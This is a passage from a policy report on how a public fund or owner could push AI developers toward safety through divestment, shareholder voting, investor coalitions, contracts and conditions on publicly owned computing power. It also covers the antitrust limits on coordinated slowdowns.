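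Companies report a much bigger difference. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) collects the cost of capital that managers mentioned in calls with investors. Until 2016, it was about the same for companies with good and bad environmental scores. Between 2016 and 2023, as large sums went into sustainable funds, it averaged about 1 percentage point lower for the greener companies, a gap more than 200 times the 0.44 basis points. Managers base investment decisions on the figure they believe, so this evidence deserves some weight. But managers may also have come to expect stricter climate rules in those years, which would make polluting projects look riskier whoever owned the shares.

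Bond markets provide weaker evidence that divestment influences companies. *Do carbon emissions affect the cost of capital?* (Kim and Pouget, 2026) found that high emitters' existing bonds trade at higher yields, but that these companies don't pay more when they issue new bonds, which is the only time they raise money from them.

### What refusal could do to an AI developer

The formula suggests that one fund's refusal to hold a listed frontier developer's shares would barely raise the developer's cost of capital. If the developer makes up 2% of the stock market, the fund has 2% of all wealth, and the developer's shares have a correlation of 0.7 with other shares, the cost of capital rises by about 0.5 basis points, or $500,000 a year on $10 billion. This assumes that the developer's shares are twice as volatile as the market, so their variance is four times the market's and the full formula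 multiplies the result by 4.

The model assumes that anyone can buy the shares. An unlisted developer raises money from a much smaller group, and few investors can provide several billion dollars at once. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review which found that exclusion has little lasting effect on listed share prices but can affect valuations elsewhere.

A public fund would have more influence over a weaker developer in a bad year, when few others want to invest. If a private developer wants $20 billion and has found only ten investors, each able to provide $2 billion, one refusal means it must run a smaller training run or look for new money. If investors have offered $60 billion, the same refusal has no effect. The strongest developers seem to be in the second position. Anthropic expected far more than that from its listing, and its shareholders Amazon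 and Google also supply it with computing power, which gives them their own reasons to keep it in business.

### When expensive money makes conduct worse

A developer short of money may also cut its precautions. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found a similar effect in heavily polluting companies, which pollute more per dollar of revenue when their cost of capital rises. Companies that already pollute little hardly change when their cost of capital falls.

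The likely reason is that a high cost of capital favours quick profits. Suppose a developer can either release a model now and earn $8 billion next year and every year after, or spend longer on safeguards and earn $4 billion next year, growing by 5% a year as customers come to trust the model. The value of each plan is next year's profit divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the growth rate. If the cost of capital is 10%, both plans are worth $80 billion. If it is 12%, the quick release is worth about $67 billion and the careful one about $57 billion.

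Hartzmark and Shue used emissions data from 2002 to 2020 to compare the fifth of firms with the highest emissions relative to revenue with the fifth with the lowest. After a year in which a heavy polluter's shares returned 10%, its emissions fell by about 8 tons per $1 million of revenue. The pattern also appeared when they used the return of the rest of the firm's industry instead, which one firm's plans for cleaner production should not affect. Eight tons per $1 million is more than the average clean firm emits, but only about 0.6% of the average for heavy polluters.

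If a fund's refusal to invest barely changes a developer's cost of capital, it will not make the developer noticeably more reckless. The more the refusal raises that cost, the greater the risk that a struggling developer will shorten its tests, unless it expects to regain the investment by improving. Sustainable funds have mostly failed to offer that prospect. According to Hartzmark and Shue, they rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions at firms that already emitted very little, and kept avoiding heavy polluters that improved. A fund for AI safety would have to state exactly what a careless developer must do to qualify again, and then invest when the developer does it.

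A higher cost of capital may also shrink the worst companies, so Hartzmark and Shue do not conclude that exclusion is harmful overall. For AI, shrinking these companies could matter more than the change in their conduct, because there is no risk of a developer losing control of a frontier model if it cannot afford a frontier training run.

### Exit against voice

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell its shares (exit) or vote with them (voice). Broccardo and colleagues compare the two in a model where each company can pay d to avoid doing harm h to the public. Some investors give other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1 in their decisions.

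Voice works even when investors have little goodwill. Consider a safeguard that costs a developer $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company loses $1,000 if it adopts the safeguard, while society gains a net $2 billion. Even if the investor gives society's gain only a thousandth of the weight of their own (λ = 0.001), they count it as $2 million and vote for the safeguard. If most investors think like this, companies adopt every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

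Exit (selling shares) demands much more of investors than voice (voting on company policy). Sellers give up a good investment, and selfish investors buy the shares and undo part of the effect. Unless the most responsible investors are willing to bear most of the cost of the safeguard themselves, the only stable outcome is that nobody sells and no company changes. Exit can also push companies into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. If most investors are purely selfish, exit does better than voice because they would vote down every safeguard, but it still generally falls short of the best outcome.

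The case for voice depends on assumptions that often fail at AI developers. In the theoretical model, shareholders can force a binding vote, and they know both the cost and the harm. Managers usually know far more about these than investors do, which weakens both voice and divestment. Broccardo and colleagues also expect founders who foresee shareholder interference to protect themselves with unequal voting rights. Anthropic's share structure already lets its founders outvote all the Class A shareholders. A buyer can also undo a successful vote by taking over the company and dropping the safeguard, though American companies now have strong defences against bids that most shareholders oppose.

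Divestment also generates publicity, an advantage the model leaves out. A shareholder vote gets attention perhaps twice, but a divestment campaign gets it whenever another well-known institution joins. That attention can change how the public, customers and politicians see a company. Investors' promises not to buy the shares back must also be credible, since they will later be tempted to do so. Broccardo and colleagues give Norway's sovereign wealth fund as an example of an investor whose promises anyone can check, because it regularly publishes its holdings.

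Norway has since shown how hard it is for a public fund to carry out such a threat against the largest technology companies. In November 2025 its parliament suspended ethics rules that might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government (The Irish Times, *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech*, 2025). The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the United States had already publicly raised concerns about the fund's sale of its Caterpillar shares. He also told parliament that the seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's equity holdings (European Pensions, *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*).

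The dispute was about war, but a fund that threatened to divest over AI safety would face the same obstacle. Alphabet trains frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon finance other companies that do. A fund that holds the whole market earns much of its return from such companies, so they have good reason to doubt that it will sell their shares.

In October 2026 a government committee proposed that Norway's Oil Fund should normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the independent ethics council would still assess companies, but the central bank, which manages the fund, would choose the response. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that Google, Microsoft and Tesla may in practice be largely safe from exclusion. If so, their managers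 could ignore the fund with little risk, unless other shareholders joined it.

For a public owner that already controls a developer, selling its stake would be counterproductive as a safety measure. The owner would lose control of the developer, and the votes would probably go to a buyer who cared less about safety.

### Selling the restricted project

If the owner's standard makes a project unprofitable, the owned developer's managers may also offer to sell it to a company that doesn't have to follow the standard.

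American manufacturers have often sold their polluting plants. *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) studied 888 such sales between 2000 and 2020. It measured the pressure on each company from investors, rating agencies, politics and publicity. A rise of one standard deviation in that pressure made a company 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9% to 31% more likely to close one or to work on reducing its pollution.

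After a sale, pollution changed no more at the sold plants than at plants that kept their owners, and efforts to reduce it did not change either. Duchin and colleagues also added up pollution across all of both companies' plants, because sellers might have kept the plants they could clean up, or buyers might have cut pollution at their other sites. The total did not fall, so in accounting terms the leakage rate was 100%, with all the pollution removed from the seller's total added to the buyer's.

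The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 4.7 points less likely to have an environmental and social rating. Many already had supply contracts or joint ventures with the seller, or formed them afterwards, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. The sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% on average, and an owner who judged managers by the risks on their own books would have rewarded them for selling.

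An AI project would be easier to transfer than a factory. Suppose the owner forbids further work on an agent that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. The managers could put the code, the weights and forty researchers into a new company, sell it to a rival, and sign a contract to use whatever it develops. A factory's capacity is limited, but a rival with more chips could train a much stronger version of the agent. The seller might also keep a copy. Leakage could therefore exceed 100%, though the project might make less progress if it depended on tools and staff that stayed behind.

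If an unrestricted buyer would pay $3 billion for the project and a buyer bound by the standard only $500 million, the extra $2.5 billion from selling without conditions would tempt both managers and owner. A public owner should therefore require its own consent for a sale, a spin-off or a licence to the weights, as it would for a release. It could make the buyer accept the same tests and inspections, and forbid the buyer to resell the project without them. If no buyer agrees, the owner can close the project and delete the weights, which a factory owner worried about jobs would find much harder. The researchers could still resign and start again elsewhere.

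### Standards that travel by contract

An owned developer can put its standard into contracts with companies the owner has no shares in. It could require cloud providers to guard its weights, or require firms that adapt its models to report accidents. A partner will agree if the business is worth more than the cost of complying. It may then apply the standard to all its work if running two systems would cost more than running one.

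Such terms are easier to apply to partners than to rivals. Google is both a partner and a rival to Anthropic. Anthropic could ask Google to protect Claude's weights in its data centres, but would have little chance of dictating how Google trains Gemini. When a developer takes over part of the safety work, its partner may also do less of it, as in the supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues.

A public fund has more influence over a developer when it offers new money than when it threatens to sell its shares. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend financing projects that would otherwise lose money, since refusing to finance profitable ones only makes room for other investors. For example, a fund could offer $5 billion at a return of 4% to any developer that accepts outside testing before each release. If private investors want 10%, the offer saves the developer $300 million a year, so the developer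 should accept if the testing and delays cost less than that. If the fund instead excluded the developer, and this raised its financing cost by 0.5 basis points, the developer would pay only $250,000 more a year on the same $5 billion. But the offer is expensive for taxpayers, and the richest developers may still refuse it.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms are an AI example of a standard spreading by contract, but they required fewer restrictions rather than more. The Pentagon is also a very large customer, with a government's power to punish refusal. A publicly owned developer would have far less leverage over the firms that sell it computing power or data.

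### Standards that travel by example

Rivals may also adopt a standard without any contract. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but this doesn't prove that they copied it. Governments were also asking for such policies, and sixteen companies promised to produce them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the same month Google DeepMind published its framework. Looser standards can spread without a contract too, and the clauses that let a developer match a careless rival may have spread this way. These examples are weak evidence that one developer's caution changes what another does, because they involve published policies rather than delayed models.

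Scarce researchers might give rivals a stronger reason to adopt the owned developer's safeguards. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by highly qualified workers is more likely to succeed than one by consumers, because a company cannot easily replace such workers. For example, if a rival had to pay 1,000 researchers an extra $200,000 a year each because it lacked the safeguards, and the safeguards cost $150 million a year, adopting them would save it $50 million a year. But researchers have mostly followed money and success so far. If only 100 of them cared, the rival would pay them the extra $20 million a year instead of adopting the safeguards.

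## Investor coalitions and owners of the whole market

A rival that can ignore a publicly owned developer still has shareholders. Many of the largest shareholders are the same across listed companies, because big pension funds and index funds buy shares in nearly all of them. These investors are called universal owners because their holdings are so broad that harm done by one company lowers the value of others they own. For example, if one developer's model helps criminals attack banks and power companies, universal owners' shares in those companies can lose value. These investors might therefore want precautions at developers in which the public owner has no shares.

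### What a universal owner gains from safety

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners* lists the ways in which one company's harm comes back to the rest of a portfolio: clean-up costs, higher insurance premiums, taxes and dearer inputs. Suppose a safeguard would cut a developer's market value by $10 billion and spare other listed companies $30 billion in expected losses. Whether an investor gains depends on how much of each it owns:

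| Investor | Share of the developer | Share of the other companies | Loss on the developer | Gain on the others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large index fund | 1% | 1% | $100 million | $300 million | +$200 million |
| Small pension fund | 0.01% | 0.01% | $1 million | $3 million | +$2 million |
| Technology fund | 2% | 0.2% | $200 million | $60 million | −$140 million |

The small pension fund gains from the safeguard but has little reason to campaign for it. If a campaign costs $5 million and raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, it is worth $20 million to the index fund and $200,000 to the pension fund. Twenty-five such pension funds would have to share the cost to break even, which is the basic case for a coalition.

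The index fund's manager also has far less at stake than the fund's clients. If the clients gained $200 million, a manager who charges 0.05% of assets a year would collect an extra $100,000 a year, and the campaign improves the odds of that gain by only a tenth. ECGI's *the battle for investor influence* describes the legal scholar Madison Condon's worry about a governance vacuum, in which no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing companies.

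The index fund itself can also lose money on the safeguard. If only $8 billion of the harm fell on listed companies, and the rest on households and governments, the safeguard would cost the fund $20 million more than it saved. Universal owners also share in the benefits of AI. If the safeguard were a three-month delay that cost other companies $25 billion in postponed productivity gains, the fund would again be better off without it.

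For catastrophes the amounts are larger and much less certain. If the world's listed shares are worth $100 trillion and a disaster would halve that, lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $50 billion to shareholders as a group. But nobody can estimate the probability that finely, so an investor can get almost any answer by choosing its own estimate. Climate investors have a similar problem, even though climate economists have produced decades of disputed damage estimates. Gosling (2025), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, sets two tests for when the theory justifies action and finds that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C has difficulty meeting either, partly because it is uncertain whether that goal is financially best for the whole portfolio.

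### Which developers these investors can reach

Owning shares in a developer is easy for a universal owner if the developer is listed. Winning a vote there is usually impossible.

| Developer | Shares | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the general vote |
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half |
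| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
| OpenAI | Unlisted in July 2026 | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Listed | No controlling shareholder |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | Founders and other Chinese investors |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Private | Founders and other Chinese investors |

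UAO puts Vanguard's holding at roughly 7% of Alphabet and 8.5% of Meta, and BlackRock's at roughly 6% of Alphabet. Even if these two managers and every other outside shareholder at Meta agreed on a safety policy, Zuckerberg could vote it down alone. Outside shareholders could win a vote at Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies train their own models, but they matter to the frontier mainly because they finance OpenAI and Anthropic and supply them with computing power.

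The stock listings of 2026 have put much more of frontier AI into ordinary portfolios. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The underwriters then exercised their option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. The buyers in the offering therefore own only about 6% of the company.

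UAO cites a late-June Reuters report that OpenAI was considering delaying its own listing to 2027. Until it lists, universal owners can hold a stake in it only through private deals like those some sovereign funds have made, or indirectly through part-owners such as Microsoft.

### What shareholders have asked of AI companies

Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the Oil Fund, is probably the closest to a true universal owner, since it holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In August 2023 it published its expectations on responsible AI. It wants boards to understand and answer for their companies' use of AI, and companies to manage the risks and explain how their systems work. It has sometimes voted accordingly, as in early 2024, when it backed a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed.

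The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, coordinates an investor coalition on ethical AI. The coalition asks technology companies to publish AI principles and show how they apply them. By 2024, about a quarter of the 200 companies the alliance assessed had published any. A company can meet most of this request by publishing a web page, so the request is much weaker than a demand for outside testing before release.

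Shareholders have made more specific requests through proposals at annual meetings:

| Company and year | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on the use of AI | About 37% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% |
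| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on how it obtains training data | About 36% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% |

The Meta figure understates outside support. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of all votes, and cast them against the proposal, the 17% in favor was about 44% of the votes cast by everyone else. The total also understated outside support in 2026 at Palantir, a data-analysis company, where 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a human-rights assessment. That figure comes from a nun whose congregation had filed a proposal there, quoted in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

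Microsoft's shareholders vote again on the misuse report on 8 December 2026. The filers want Microsoft to check whether customers such as armies use its technology to violate human rights. They now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, almost four times as much as last year's group but still a very small part of the company.

None of these proposals would have stopped a training run or delayed a model. Votes on such proposals are also usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. They may still embarrass directors, and a report can give outsiders facts to use later.

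The largest asset managers have become less willing to vote for such requests. According to NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), BlackRock supported over 40% of environmental and social resolutions in 2021 and under 2% in 2025. Shareholders may also soon have fewer resolutions to vote on, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting these proposals through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). A founder-controlled company would risk less by refusing them, because other shareholders could not outvote the founder.

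### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+, the largest attempt at joint pressure by universal owners, began in December 2017. Hundreds of investors asked around 170 of the world's biggest corporate emitters to make their boards responsible for climate risk, cut emissions across their whole supply chains, and publish what they were doing. In 2023 the investors added a demand that companies carry out plans to meet their targets.

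By late 2022, about three-quarters of the companies had committed in some form to net zero emissions by 2050, though governments, customers and falling prices for clean energy were also pushing them in that direction.

There is much less evidence of lower emissions. The economists Atta-Darkua, Glossner, Krueger and Matos studied institutional investors that had joined climate initiatives of this kind. They found that these investors made their portfolios cleaner mostly by moving money into companies that already emitted less. They found little sign that the investors had persuaded the companies they kept to cut emissions.

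An AI coalition would find it easier to follow each developer closely because there are only a handful. But it would have no standard measure of harm comparable to tons of carbon. Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a safety policy far more easily than whether its models have become less dangerous, so an AI coalition would be even more likely than a climate coalition to obtain promises rather than reductions in risk.

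Large members began to leave once the demands grew. In February 2024, the asset-management arms of JPMorgan and State Street withdrew, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting. A sister group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, once included 18 of the 20 largest American managers, according to NYU Stern. It relaunched in February 2026 without its commitment to net zero by 2050 and without any top-tier American firm.

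Republican politicians had attacked these alliances for years, and some departures may have been due more to those attacks than to the demands. Either way, a coalition that relies on the biggest managers can lose them just when it starts to make costly demands.

### The coal case

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024. They claimed that the three asset managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less, and that this had raised the price of coal. According to the Climate Litigation Database's case summary, *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states relied on two federal laws. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act restricts buying or using shares in ways that lessen competition, but exempts passive investors.

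In August 2025 a federal judge let the main claims go ahead. The judge had to assume that the states' account was true, so the ruling establishes only that the conduct they described could be illegal. But that conduct should worry anyone planning an AI coalition. It included joining climate initiatives at about the same time, making public commitments, and voting against coal company directors for failing to disclose climate risks. The judge also counted the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign of an agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) also lists meetings with coal company managers and similar votes on disclosure.

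Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also accepted five years of restrictions, some of which do not concern the climate. It may not pressure a company by selling its shares or threatening to, so it could not threaten to sell Alphabet shares over untested models. According to NYU Stern, Vanguard also agreed not to oppose directors as a way to change a company's environmental or social conduct.

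The settlement also weakens the universal-owner argument. Under it, Vanguard must vote for the best long-term returns of the investors "in each fund". A fund that tracks the whole market might gain from a safeguard at Meta, while a Vanguard technology fund that owns Meta but few of the companies the safeguard protects might lose. Vanguard would then have to vote the first fund's Meta shares for the safeguard and the second fund's against it.

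BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. State Street called the suit "baseless and without merit", according to Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). NYU Stern thinks the two firms have a strong defence, because cheap renewable power explains the fall in coal output better than a climate club does. In the spring of 2026, the firms asked the judge to drop claims made on behalf of electricity buyers. Texas will soon have a Democratic attorney general, as Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reported in November. He may be less keen on the case, but the other states could continue without him.

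### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Developers face the same law more directly, since they compete with one another. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could keep pace. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. The plaintiffs argue that the companies had agreed to give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

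The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to an agreement between the companies. Developers say they can't slow down alone, so the suit would still allow the kind of slowdown they are least likely to undertake.

In another recent case, a federal judge in New Mexico let buyers proceed with claims that Hess, Pioneer and other oil companies had conspired to slow shale production, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. But Michigan lost a case alleging that oil companies had colluded to delay the move to clean energy. The court was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused customers to overpay, according to Drugmand's *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (2026). The AI subscribers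 may have the same difficulty, because they would have to show what an unreleased model would have been worth to them. Four public statements may also fall short of an agreement.

Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant it, and the administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

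### Whether a safety standard restricts output

Supporters of joint standards argue that asking every developer to pass the same test differs from asking them all to produce less, because a test improves the product and leaves each company free to set its own prices and pace. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the antitrust agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition and that clearer guidance would encourage such coordination. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies already have more room to work together than the argument over a waiver suggests.

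This argument is strong for some demands and weak for others. As with the votes of the Sanders fund, it is easier to justify asking for accident reports or access for outside evaluators than asking for a three-month delay. A shared limit on the size of training runs is effectively a limit on output. The demands that would do most to slow a race are therefore the hardest to defend.

Good motives are not much of a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which American engineers refused to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that only Congress could make such an exception. Anyone who argues that AI companies must agree to slow down because competing is unsafe is making the same argument as the engineers.

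Universal owners also have a motive that looks bad in court, because they profit when the companies they own compete less. In the coal case, the states said that the managers had benefited from higher energy prices. A fund that demanded the same delay from Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic could be protecting the public, its profits, or both. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse, and critics would probably judge the developers' shareholders at least as harshly.

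A coalition can lower the risk by publishing its demands, keeping prices and release dates out of its discussions, and letting each member decide how to vote. These steps may not be enough, since the Texas judge treated similar votes as evidence even without a written agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the fear of being sued may deter clearly beneficial cooperation even if no one is sued.

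A public owner that already controlled one developer could run into antitrust law if it led such a coalition. If a fund controlled OpenAI and asked Google's shareholders to demand a three-month delay, a court could treat the request as one competitor asking another to slow down. A federal fund might claim antitrust immunity, but the pension funds it had recruited could not. The fund would face less legal risk if it published OpenAI's test results and let other investors decide for themselves what to ask of Google.

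## Conditions set through publicly owned computing power

A supplier can set conditions without winning a shareholder vote or recruiting other investors. Frontier developers depend heavily on suppliers of computing power, because a large training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If a public owner rented out such chips, it could demand safety tests from any customer, including developers in which it owns no shares.

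Training on this scale is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the size of some sites from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made an early case for overseeing AI through the companies that supply its computing power. They compared these companies to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. A computing provider would secure the models on its machines, record how customers use them, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper proposed these as legal duties for private providers, but a public cloud could write most of them into its rental contracts.

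### What a public cloud could check

The public cloud would check who a customer is before renting out a large cluster. Providers already hold names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest investigating customers the way banks investigate risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. Very few customers want enough chips for frontier training, so thorough checks would be affordable, though they would not show who gets the model after training.

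The cloud's operator could also require customers to report any training run above a set size, and check the reports against its billing records. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer can do at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. With a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, the operator could tell from the bill that the customer had enough computing power to cross the threshold, but not whether it did.

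Power use and traffic between machines can help the provider work out whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such data to tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 499 other jobs. If the provider first excluded jobs too small to matter, leaving 200 including the 20 training runs, the false alarms would fall to 9. Customers can also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down.

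Safety testing is much harder to check. A provider normally can't see a customer's code, data or model, so it doesn't know whether the customer ran a particular test. It could ask for a report from an outside evaluator, but it couldn't confirm that the evaluator tested the same model the customer later sold. Chips that keep data encrypted while processing it might eventually let customers prove which tests were run on which model without revealing the model itself, but Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this needed more research.

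A public cloud could get around the problem by requiring customers to let an inspector examine the model. Developers would have good reason to resist, because the weights are among their most valuable secrets and the cloud's owner might also own a competitor.

If a customer breaks the terms, the provider can easily close its account. But the provider cannot yet reliably switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it can't tell them apart. Developers also regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so one that loses access in the middle of a training run may lose only the training done since the last copy, and could continue from that copy on someone else's chips.

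The strength of the threat of suspension therefore depends on how much it would cost the developer to find other chips. Suppose the public cloud charges $2 per chip-hour and private clouds charge $3. A developer that rents 50,000 chips from the public cloud for a year saves $438 million, and should accept any tests and delays that cost it less than that. It might accept more if the private clouds were full.

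### How much computing power governments have

No government programme described here comes close to offering a frontier developer what it needs. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, and the next two, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at about 946 and 824. Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even a much larger error would not change the comparison with public machines:

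| Programme | Computing power | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Equal to about 5,000 H100 chips in 2024 | American researchers, and start-ups with federal grants |
| CalCompute, California | Not yet built | Not yet decided |
| AI Research Resource, UK | About 6,500 chips in April 2026 | British researchers and companies |
| EuroHPC, European Union | About 24,000 chips in its largest machine | European researchers and companies |

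The H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power. SpaceX's older data centre, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that all the computing time then allocated to its AI projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The Sanders bill's definition of AI services starts at 10²⁵ operations for a single model, more than three times that total. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The pilot has since added other machines.

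*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $35 million over five years to a centre that will turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The money pays for a shared portal, training and user support, not a frontier cluster. NSF also counts more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies, so the programme depends partly on firms that a public owner might want to constrain.

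NAIRR's terms include conditions, but a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept them. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects required progress reports and required all results to be open and publishable. It gave priority to research on testing AI systems and protecting them from attack. Choosing which projects get chips in this way supports safety, but it does not affect developers who never apply.

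California's CalCompute exists only in statute. Under the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a 14-member consortium is to design a public cloud that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI and report by 1 January 2027. That wording would allow safety conditions. But this section of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The consortium cannot form before then, according to *What the Consortium Does* by the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. In the State of California's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the report as due and shows none filed.

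Access to the UK's public AI supercomputers is free, but projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A minister's written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn in Cambridge. A newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, has since joined them.

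Each project gets only a small part of these machines. UKRI's *AI Open Access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 1.4 million chip-hours per project, equivalent to running about 160 chips for a year. At the speed CSET uses for an H100, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, even if the chips ran constantly.

The government plans to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT (2026)). Twenty times April's total would equal about 130,000 of today's chips, fewer than Colossus 1 had in early 2025. The plans include a £750 million supercomputer, and DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) puts its expected power demand at 20 to 30 megawatts by the financial year 2029/30, or 2% to 3% of what New Carlisle can already draw. The department will keep control of the access policy whoever hosts the machine, so it could add a safety condition without the host's permission.

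EuroHPC, through which the EU and European states jointly buy supercomputers, has a larger machine, JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025. EuroHPC's AI Factories give small companies and start-ups free computing time. The EU has also planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, about as many as Colossus 1 had when it first took the record in 2024. Private partners would pay for much of these sites, so public bodies would have to negotiate safety terms with them.

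Governments would also have to build quickly. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, if a government ordered a cluster as large as the largest data centre at the time and it took two years to open, it would open with about 9% of the capacity of the largest one by then.

Smaller machines can still help with testing, because an outside evaluator needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it. A public owner could use smaller machines to examine open-weight models whose developers would never sign a contract with it, but it could not make anyone fix any problems it found.

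### Ways around a public cloud

Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres, so a public cloud could influence them only if they ran short of chips. That can happen even to large developers. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. If Anthropic will rent from a competitor, it might also rent from a government that controlled OpenAI, provided it found the price and inspection requirements acceptable.

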